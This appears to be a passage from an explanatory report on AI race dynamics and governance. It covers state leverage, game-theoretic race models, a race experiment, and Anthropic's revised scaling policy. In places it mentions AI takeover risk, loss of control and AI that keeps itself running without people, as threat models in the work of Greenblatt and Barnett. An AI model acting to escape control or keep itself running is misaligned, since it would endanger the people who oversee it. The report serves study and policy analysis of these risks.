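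The country's own companies would meanwhile lose a tool they increasingly need. Leicht observes that technology companies long put up with Brussels's rules because of the size of the European market, but that this leverage has lately started to fail. He expects the terms available to middle powers to get worse as AI becomes more important, and he advises them to negotiate early.

An investor has leverage over a company when the company has few other sources of money. If a sovereign wealth fund withdraws $5 billion from a popular company's funding round, other investors will probably replace it within weeks. The same $5 billion could give the fund substantial influence over a weaker company with no other offers.

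A state with power to supply has influence over AI developers mainly because it can save them time. In the United States, a typical new power plant waits about five years for a grid connection. A state that can supply a large site within a year therefore offers a head start of several years, and could ask for outside inspections in return. A discount on power would give it little influence, because electricity is only a small share of the cost of an AI data centre once the hardware is included. Threatening to cut the power later would also be less useful, because it would discourage anyone from building there again.

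Nuclear weapons do badly on the fifth question. Using them would invite retaliation, so other states are unlikely to believe a nuclear threat over a training run unless they think the holder believes its survival is at stake. The weapons are more useful for stopping whoever leads in AI from imposing its will, but they would lose that value if AI made it possible to destroy them all in a first strike. Using force or chokepoints to stop a race is a separate question from using them to bargain for access to AI.

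Trusted technical evidence gives an actor more influence as an offer than as a threat. Suppose a Swiss institute develops a reliable way to tell from a data centre's hardware whether someone is training a forbidden model. The US and Chinese governments might each accept the institute's findings when they would not accept the other's. The institute would be hard to replace, since trust takes years to build. But it can't threaten to withhold its findings to win concessions, because that would destroy the trust. It also has little influence until the two governments want something checked.

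### Matching the plan to the time available

Once an actor knows how much time it can gain by using its influence, it can choose a plan that fits within that time. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks five plans for dealing with unaligned AI by how much political will they require.

| Plan | Source of the time | Time or resources | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
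| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety work during a slow, controlled advance |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | A leading company's own lead | 2 to 9 months | Urgent safety work, then a fast and possibly "janky" handoff of work to AI |
| D | Almost no support from the institution | A small internal team with limited computing power | The team gets what safety research it can from AI and prepares a plausibly safe handoff |
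| E | None | Almost no dedicated effort | People concentrate on raising political will |

In 2025 Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He has since raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19%, compared with about 45% for Plan D. These are one researcher's judgements, and the order of the plans is more reliable than the exact figures. He recommended putting most effort into Plans C and D, which makes the leaders and staff of AI companies especially important.

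Probably no American developer now has enough of a lead for Plan C, since the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic are about equal. One company may be further ahead with unreleased models, but it can't see its rivals' unreleased models. If all the American developers slowed down together, their lead of three to seven months over the best open-weight models would be enough for Plan C but too little for Plan B. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would be enough for Plan B.

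Plans A to C need a superpower or a leading company, so a middle power can't carry them out alone, but it can make a better plan more likely. If a group of states raised the chance of getting Plan A instead of Plan D by two percentage points, the overall risk would fall by about half a point on the more recent figures. This reduction would be worth nearly 1% of each state's position, using the formula in the last section with risk at 45%. The group would still need to prepare for Plan D, because Plan A might remain unlikely.

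### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Some levers disappear because AI itself changes. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments would still be able to restrain AI if they later decided that they had to. He has in mind an international ban on training runs above an agreed amount of computing power, with AI chips gathered in monitored data centres. He identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose this option and judges how reversible each would be:

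- Almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms; new methods that need less training or get more from running a model for longer; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; and the release of AI that can keep itself running without people.
- Difficult to reverse: losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small sites; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; and geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China.
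- Reversible: tampering with the monitoring of chips; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspections; and weak enforcement.

The main reason to stop dangerous models before they are trained is that running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The developer also can't prove that it has deleted every copy. The files of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

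Progress in algorithms weakens even a well-enforced limit on computing power. It reduces the computing power needed for a given capability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 after two years at the low estimate and about 28 at the high one. Inspectors might find a cluster of 11,000 chips but would have little hope of finding one of 28.

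Barnett says there are no clear points of no return, so governments may learn only afterwards that they have passed one. He wants them to act early by tracking chips, improving ways to monitor them and keeping the supply chain concentrated. A sceptic could object that a warning without a threshold justifies action at any time. Barnett replies that these steps impose a relatively small burden now and do not commit anyone to a halt. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. Readers who think the danger is smaller will see less reason to accept even a modest burden.

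Keeping restraint possible also burdens some countries more than others. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and giving them remote access instead. For India or Brazil, that would mean renting computing power that a foreign government could switch off. A second maker of EUV machines would make buyers safer but would give inspectors another supply chain to watch. A middle power that wants to preserve the option of restraint should therefore ask for guaranteed access in return for not building up its own stock of chips.

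### Signs that an actor overrates its leverage

An actor has probably overestimated its leverage if one or more of these is true:

- It quotes its market share but has no estimate of how long a replacement would take. China's 99% share of gallium sounds almost as strong as ASML's monopoly, but other countries could replace the gallium much sooner.
- It counts a lever that it can't use without someone else's consent. A Dutch minister who relies on ASML should know which German and American suppliers could stop its production.
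- It has worked out what the target would lose but has no plan to compensate its own exporters. The target will notice this and doubt the threat.
- The target is building a replacement and has stopped offering anything in return for continued supply.
- It adds together levers that it couldn't use at the same time. A government can't credibly plan to keep a developer out of its market and also invite it to build a large data centre there.
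- It takes credit for things that would have happened anyway. The political scientist David Baldwin, whose approach *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) adopts, argued that economic pressure should be compared with what would have happened without it. By that standard, a safety test that a developer had already planned is no evidence of a regulator's leverage. A six-month delay to a rival's programme could be a success even if the rival never gives in.

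## Predicting how rivals will respond

When one actor slows its AI development, its rivals can slow down too or use the time to get ahead. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help identify which response would be in a rival's interest. The rival's actual response also depends on what it believes and who makes the decision.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

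Many people who think an AI race is unavoidable describe it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game developed in 1950 by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the research organisation RAND. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep silent than if they both betray. An AI race has the same structure if each country would rather rush whatever its rival does, to avoid losing if the rival rushes and to be sure of winning if the rival slows down. Both then rush, although both would have preferred a slower pace.

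In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares, because in either case a hunter gains nothing by switching alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter will settle for a hare if he doubts that his partner will go after the stag.

The remedy for an AI race depends on whether the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country gains by breaking a promise to slow down, so breaking it must carry a penalty large enough to cancel the gain. In a stag hunt, each country wants to keep its promise as long as it expects the other to do the same, so it mainly needs reassurance that the other will.

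In a stag hunt, expectations can become self-fulfilling. If officials in Washington declare that China will certainly race, and speed up for that reason, China has more reason to race. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interest, partly because it makes a rival more likely to race.

### How much trust a slowdown needs

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argued in a 2026 essay that the race may be closer to a stag hunt. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country rushes to superintelligence alone, 60% if its rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes.

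To compare these outcomes, the country also has to assign a value to each world that might follow. Suppose it assigns 1 to a world order it leads, 0.4 to one its rival leads, 0.7 to a mixed order and 0 to extinction. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. These values are illustrative and are not Carlsmith's.

| | The rival slows down | The rival rushes |
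|---|---|---|
| The country slows down | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| The country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | average of 0.50 and 0.16 = 0.33 |

In this stag hunt, the country should do what its rival does. If the rival slows down, slowing down gives the country a payoff of 0.63, compared with 0.50 for rushing. If the rival rushes, rushing gives it 0.33, compared with 0.16 for slowing down.

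The country will rarely be sure what its rival intends. By slowing down, it gains 0.13 if the rival also slows down and loses 0.17 if the rival rushes. Slowing down is therefore better on average if the probability that the rival will slow down is above about 57% (0.17 divided by 0.30).

A weaker country needs less confidence that its rival will slow down before it is worth slowing down itself. If it would win a mutual race only one time in ten, rushing against a rushing rival is worth 0.19 to it, and the threshold falls to about 21%. A country that would win nine times in ten has more to lose by slowing down alone, so its threshold is about 70%. The example assumes that whoever slows down alone loses, so it leaves out a leader far enough ahead to slow down and still win. Carlsmith calls slowing down from that position "burning a lead".

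If each country put the risk from its own project at 30% but still put its rival's at 60%, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, because rushing alone would be worth 0.70 to each country and mutual restraint only 0.63. Overconfidence about one's own safety work alone can therefore make restraint unstable. Treating extinction as much worse than a bad world order makes restraint easier to sustain. With Carlsmith's original risks, valuing extinction at −1 instead of 0 lowers the threshold from 57% to about 29%.

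Carlsmith also describes a case in which slowing down is the best choice whatever the rival does, because a second rushing country adds to the danger the first has created. Suppose both countries end up with a superintelligence, either system could cause extinction, and their failures are independent. Humanity then has only a 20% chance of surviving (0.5 × 0.4). If the survivors live in a mixed order worth 0.7, joining the rush is worth 0.14, slightly less than the 0.16 from letting the rival rush alone.

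### When a shared danger does not deter

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) at RAND use a simple model to find when the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to develop artificial general intelligence receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

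The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c. The left-hand side is a country's average gain from accelerating while its rival holds back. If c is greater, the race is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, as in a stag hunt.

With illustrative values of 10 for A, 4 for B and 20% for x, the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 6, or 1.8. If both countries stay at the baseline, each gets 7 on average. If c is 1, a country that accelerates alone gets 7.8, so it is tempted to do so. If c is 3, it gets only 5.8 and has no reason to move first. Even then, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. If c is 6, that threshold falls to 30%.

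In this model, a country that is sure its rival will accelerate won't hold back, however great the harm. It would suffer that harm whatever it did, so only the prize for being first affects its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a pessimistic conclusion through the same mechanism. The catastrophe would strike both sides alike, so it cancels out, and the fear that the other will get there first dominates.

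The cancellation holds only if a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries could be more dangerous than one. In the example above, if the second racer increased the harm by more than 1.8, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival was already racing.

An AI race lasts for years, so Abraham and colleagues consider repeated choices as well as a single one. In a repeated game, the threat of retaliation can normally sustain cooperation. If either country accelerates, the other can accelerate from then on, and the loss of future cooperation may outweigh the brief gain. This works less well in an AI race because the arrival of artificial general intelligence ends the game, so retaliation may come too late.

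A government will therefore find restraint much harder to justify if it believes the decisive breakthrough is close. In the earlier case where c is 1, a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that countries also earn something from AI in every round before the decisive one. If each round has a 10% chance of producing artificial general intelligence, restraint is stable as long as mutual caution earns a country about 0.09 more per round than accelerating alone would. Customers who prefer safer products might provide that much. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be 0.8.

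Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. If both come to judge that the risks outweigh the benefits, their interests allow cooperation, but each would still need a way to verify what the other is doing.

### How a lead changes the game

The RAND model assumes that the countries are equally capable, which no two real rivals are. An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), allows for differences. In it, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, and more safety makes it slower. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety is the probability that the world avoids disaster.

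The result depends partly on *enmity*, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A firm with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, while a firm with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's strength and the leader is ahead by 0.3, on the same scale as safety. If enmity is 0.5, each team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, and the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.6 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, and a 30% chance of winning safely is worth no more to it than a 60% chance that the leader wins safely. At a safety level of 0.6, the risk of disaster is 40%. If enmity is 1, the leader's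 limit falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that having more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger. They were surprised to find that the danger can also increase when teams know more about each other. If a lagging team knows exactly how far behind it is, it also knows how much safety it would have to give up to win.

Information has the opposite effect in a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises. Two firms choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a safe pace. The two findings are compatible because news that a rival is only just ahead can encourage a final sprint, while a firm that is trying to go slowly needs to know that its rival is not secretly pulling away. Fudenberg and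 Koh also found that racing continues indefinitely when the risk is low and that a high enough risk rules it out.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, adapted the Armstrong model to two states at KU Leuven, a Belgian university. Each state either races or pauses. The outcome depends on four variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
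- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, a state that loses safely gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the benefit of winning safely. At 1, losing control is as bad as winning safely is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the stronger or faster state wins.

Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing carries none. The 15% figure draws on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as permanent loss of control. Counting how many people put a risk at 10% or more can't produce an estimate of exactly 15%, so the figure is a judgement.

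Four kinds of strategic world can result:

1. In *harmony*, both states pause out of self-interest, because the possible catastrophe is worse than anything they could gain by racing.
2. In *preemption*, both race. The prisoner's dilemma is one case of this.
3. In *trust*, both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to. This is the stag hunt.
4. In *subversion*, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

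The paper's formulas give the cost at which one world turns into another. The table applies them with W = 1 and σ = 0.2, one of the combinations that Roussel and colleagues plot. The first column shows the leader's chance of winning if both states race or both pause.

| Leader's chance | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | does not occur | above 2.2 |
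| 75% | C below 0.6 | does not occur | 0.6 to 1.6 | above 1.6 |
| 90% | does not occur | does not occur | C below 2.2 | above 2.2 |

A government that equated losing control with the death of its population would surely put C above 2.2, and under these settings it should be willing to pause. But this result depends heavily on the settings. Between equal rivals, harmony begins at a C of about 1.2 if W falls to 0.7, and at about 8.9 if W stays at 1 and σ is halved. Lower uncertainty encourages racing because a small gain in speed then decides the winner more reliably.

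Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins, even when both pause. Their "pause" is therefore closer to a slow and perfectly safe race than to a halt. A laggard would be less willing to agree to a slow race it expected to lose than to a halt that kept things as they were.

The paper argues that governments see losing control of AI as increasingly harmful, which would bring a stable moratorium nearer. It points to open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023. These show growing concern, but not that any government now values avoiding a catastrophe above winning. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Dung co-authored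 this paper as well as *Against racing to AGI* and the Rendall paper on the risks of an AI race, so the three are not independent evidence that racing is irrational.

### Should the laggard stop first?

Some opponents of racing argue that a laggard should pause, because if it is bound to lose, it is better to lose to a leader that has had time to be careful. Once the leader sees that nobody is chasing it, it can also slow down and still win. The laggard doesn't have to be confident that the leader will slow down, because even a small chance of that lowers the expected risk.

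The argument depends on several conditions. The laggard must have no chance of winning at present speeds, gain nothing worthwhile from finishing second, and prefer a world led by its rival to a takeover by AI. The leader must be able to tell whether the laggard has resumed and be sure that it could restart in time to stay ahead.

The KU Leuven model suggests a less cooperative laggard. In the table's case where the leader would win 90% of the time, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 10% to about 19% if it races while the leader pauses. With C at 1, racing is worth about 0.13 to the laggard and pausing only 0.10, so it races. With C at 3, racing is worth about 0.08, so it pauses.

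These different predictions come from different assumptions. One is about the laggard's chances. In the KU Leuven model they never fall to zero, whereas pausing from behind makes most sense when the race is already lost. Suppose the laggard uses the same values as in Carlsmith's example, and the leader would use any extra time to cut its risk of extinction from 60% to 40%. The laggard can then compare its own chance of winning with the chance that the leader will respond to a pause:

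| Laggard's chance of winning if both rush | How likely the leader must be to respond before stopping pays |
|---|---|
| None | any chance at all |
| 5% | above 21% |
| 10% | above 43% |
| 24% or more | stopping never pays |

The other assumption is about how bad it is to lose. In the KU Leuven case above, W is 1, so the laggard gets nothing from a safe world that its rival leads. If that world were worth 0.4 to the laggard, it would stop racing once C passed about 0.9 rather than about 2.2. A leader can therefore encourage a laggard to stop by making defeat less frightening, for example by credibly committing to share the benefits of AI and leave other governments in place. Threatening the laggard with permanent domination gives it a reason to keep racing at any odds. A laggard that regards its rival's victory as no better than an AI takeover has no reason to stop.

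Pausing from behind also has a practical problem. A laggard with no chance of winning probably isn't why the leader is hurrying, so its pause will gain little time. A laggard close enough to frighten the leader is probably also close enough to hope to win. China, only months behind, is close enough for both. Its government is unlikely to stop first just because that is the best choice in some models.

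Revealing how far along a programme is looks more promising when the leader overestimates the laggard. If a developer or state knows that its programme has stalled, but the leader expects it to catch up soon, revealing the truth does it little harm and gives the leader one less reason to rush. The leader would need good evidence, because a laggard that was secretly catching up would also have a motive to claim that it had stalled.

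### How people behaved in an experimental race

The models assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people actually play. Its online game adapts an earlier theoretical model that Han worked on, *To regulate or not* (2019), and has two people each play a company in a technology race.

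In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, every round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone furthest received a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

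Only the winner could suffer a setback, which would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by its group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Under these rules, a single Unsafe move was enough to win a nine-round race against somebody who always played Safe. Even in the 90% group, that move carried only a 10% risk of a setback, so a player who made it could expect about 99 points, compared with 59 from playing Safe throughout and sharing the prize.

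The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and included 338 in their main analysis. The results supported neither of the main preregistered predictions. People were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

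People played Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10% group (one caption in the paper reverses this). The researchers added that group after seeing how people in the other two had behaved, so some of the difference could come from when they recruited the participants.

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns after the data have been collected. When a participant had just played Safe in an evenly matched race, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. In the statistical model the researchers specified in advance, the effect of the rival's last move was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

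The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player was more likely to switch to Unsafe the further behind they were. This was statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the main analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were further behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose it again.

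Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated populations of players who followed simple strategies. At a maximum risk of 10%, always playing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, while at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. The simulation matched the experiment best when it included a lot of random behaviour, so these strategies explain only part of what people did.

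An experiment of this kind can show that people may take more risks because a rival has done so, even when the danger to themselves has not changed. It can't show how strongly a government would react, because a president has advisers, intelligence reports and months to decide, while the participants had two minutes per move and a few pounds at stake. Every participant was also in a race, so the results can't show how much less risk people would have taken without a competitor.

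The experiment is least informative about catastrophic risk. In it, a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the loser too. The experiment left out this shared danger, which can turn an AI race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The small difference between the 60% and 90% groups is therefore poor evidence that governments would ignore a growing risk of extinction.

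### More than two players

Most of these models have two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this by pointing out that computing power and talent are highly concentrated, but they expect restraint to get harder as more states become able to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and several of these programmes were run by people who dismissed concerns about safety.

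Suppose that a country with the 57% threshold from Carlsmith's example faces several rivals, any one of which could spoil a slowdown by rushing. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of slowing down, there is a 59% chance that five rivals all do so. With six, the chance falls to 53%, which is below the threshold, so the country should rush.

The figure of 72 programmes exaggerates the problem, since very few of those programmes could afford to train a frontier model today. And if one government can bind all the rivals, they don't decide independently. If Washington bound its developers, an agreement with China would be more like the two-player games. But a government is not really a single player, since a president facing an election may prefer a quick success to a slowdown whose benefits arrive after the next term.

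### Different beliefs about the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Carlsmith warns that the situation could be worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma if one actor doesn't believe in the danger.

In his example, a country that put every risk of extinction at zero would value rushing alone at 1 and mutual restraint at 0.7. It would rush whatever its rival did. If it also thought it had a 60% chance of winning a mutual race, it would value that race at 0.76, so it would reject even an agreement it expected everyone to keep. Evidence about the danger might change its mind, but reassurance or proof that the others had slowed down would not.

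In the KU Leuven formulas, whether a state should answer a rival's pause with its own also depends heavily on how risky it believes racing is. Between two equal rivals, with W at 1 and σ at 0.2, a state that puts the risk from racing at 15% should pause in response if C is above about 0.8. If it puts the risk at only 2% and expects the same gain in speed from racing, C has to be above about 12. A cautious state that assumes its rival shares its view of the risk could therefore badly misjudge how the rival will respond.

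An actor trying to predict a rival should look for evidence of what the rival's decision-makers believe, and give more weight to actions that require a sacrifice than to speeches. A government that delays a profitable model after a failed safety test shows more concern than one that signs a declaration. A failure to slow down is harder to interpret. A government may fear the technology and still race because it is convinced that everyone else will.

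### What happens after somebody wins

Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one state builds superintelligence, so only the winner's safety matters. They acknowledge that the loser might carry on and build its own. This would affect the incentives in two ways.

If the loser could catch up a few months later, being first would be worth less and both states would have less reason to rush. Abraham and colleagues also consider the possibility that the second country would have an advantage, because it could learn from the first one's work. Rendall and colleagues report doubts about decisive strategic advantage, and these doubts are therefore also reasons to expect more restraint than a winner-takes-all model predicts.

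If a careful developer built superintelligence first, its caution alone would not protect anyone from a careless rival's system built later. Suppose the leader's system carried a 5% risk of catastrophe and the rival's carried 30%. If the failures were independent, the combined risk would be about 34%. To keep the risk near 5%, the leader would have to help the rival make its system safe, find a reliable defence against that system, or prevent the rival from building it.

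## What a developer can do alone

A developer that fears a careless rival can act without an agreement or anyone's consent. It can stay at the frontier to gain influence, build a lead and use it to work on safety, stop development and publish safety research, make its evidence of danger public, or bind itself to conditions. Some of these options conflict, since a developer that has stopped can't also build a lead.

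### Staying at the frontier to gain influence

Staying at the frontier directly preserves a company's position. It improves the situation only if what the company does there makes others more careful, which requires rivals to copy its safety practices or government officials to act on its advice.

Anthropic has some evidence of such influence. In September 2023 it published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks.

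It is hard to know how much of this depended on Anthropic's place at the frontier. Holden Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, developed and pitched the idea in 2023. He did not join Anthropic full-time until January 2025. METR might have persuaded the other companies without Anthropic's example.

The strategy is failing if rivals copy the company's products but not its safeguards, or if the company keeps weakening its own safeguards to keep up.

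### Building a lead and spending it on safety

A company that "burns a lead" slows down to work on safety while it is still ahead, aiming to keep first place. Carlsmith points out that a single cautious company can do this without a central authority, so burning a lead carries less risk of concentrating power than a collective slowdown. But the company can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts, and when every developer is racing to build a lead, nobody may get a long one.

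Building the lead can also bring a dangerous capability sooner. Suppose developers would reach that capability in 36 months at their present pace. One of them speeds up and could get there in 29 months, and its rivals respond by speeding up enough to get there in 32. The leader can now stop for three months without letting anyone pass it, but the capability still arrives four months earlier than it would have without the race. Those three months may be more useful than earlier ones, because the company can study a model that is already close to the dangerous level.

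A company can use this option only if it has a lead it can measure, which no developer clearly has now. Before it gets one, it should decide how large a lead is enough and what it will do with the time. The plan is failing if the lead shrinks faster than the company solves the problems it slowed down for, or if the company reaches its target lead and then decides it needs a larger one.

### Stopping and falling behind

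A company can slow down or stop even though it will fall behind, which Carlsmith calls "dropping out of the race." It might do this to reduce the pressure on others slightly, because it hopes that everyone in its place would do the same, or because it believes that it must not itself endanger humanity, even if somebody else will.

A company that drops out of frontier development can still publish safety research for others to use, and it might do more of it than before. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 5 for safety research. After dropping out, it loses most of its customers and can afford only 20 units, but it uses half of them for safety research and so does twice as much as before. If it could afford fewer than 10 units and still used half for safety, it would do less than it did at the frontier.

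The company would also need models worth studying. It could use open-weight models, which lag behind the frontier, but it couldn't examine other companies' unreleased systems. It would influence other developers by producing results they trust and can easily apply. Dropping out is failing if they ignore the research, or if the company's customers and best engineers go to rivals and speed them up.

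### Making evidence of danger public

A company can also try to improve the situation by showing others what its models can do. Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, from the public and launched Project Glasswing to find software flaws with it. The model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the project's first weeks. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a 2026 essay discussed below, credits Anthropic's decision with prompting Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's federal office for information security, to call for a German AI safety institute.

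A company gets more leverage from evidence that outsiders can confirm. A reader of that essay doubted that holding the model back would have been enough by itself, since politicians could have dismissed the decision as arrogance or hype. The reader thought it mattered that banks with large security budgets also told the US Treasury that the model was significant.

Some dangers are harder to demonstrate than software flaws. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the models pose a low risk of helping someone make a weapon. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

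Publishing evidence of a model's dangers may also help the company commercially, because a frightening demonstration shows customers how capable the model is. The strategy is failing if the warnings attract customers but governments don't respond, or if rivals use the warnings to decide what to build next.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

A company can promise to stop, or to add safeguards, under stated conditions. This helps if it makes the company do safety work it would otherwise postpone, or if it encourages rivals to make similar promises. The promise needs somebody who can impose consequences for breaking it, such as employees who would leave or a regulator. The clearest sign of failure is that the company rewrites a condition when it is close to meeting it.

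Anthropic's 2023 policy made if-then commitments: if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help create biological weapons, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025.

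Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. One threshold is an AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a system make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans at that threshold include security research, logs of all critical development work and outside review of its risk assessments. The company makes no general promise to stop if it can't make the argument.

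Two conditional promises to delay development and deployment remain:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

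If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise a delay. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Neither promise to delay looks likely to have much effect at present. The first applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, which it doesn't, and the second no longer applies if even one competitor near the frontier is careless.

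In place of the old pledge, Anthropic now publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, with public goals on which it grades itself, and a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Outside experts must review the Risk Reports in some circumstances.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is that the overall danger depends on all developers. If a careful developer stopped while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

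The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade others of the danger. But it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed one, and the US government had moved towards competitiveness and growth. The company might also have been unable to reach the higher levels alone. A RAND report found that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

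Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the pledge was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have required it to pause, perhaps for years, and he saw little public benefit in that. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

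He also thinks a promise works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 goal of making models hard to trick into helping with weapons met that standard, and many departments worked together to reach it. When the company turned to ASL-4, the goals were so daunting that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

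### The criticism and the replies

Much of the criticism was about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable. He added that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had presented the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

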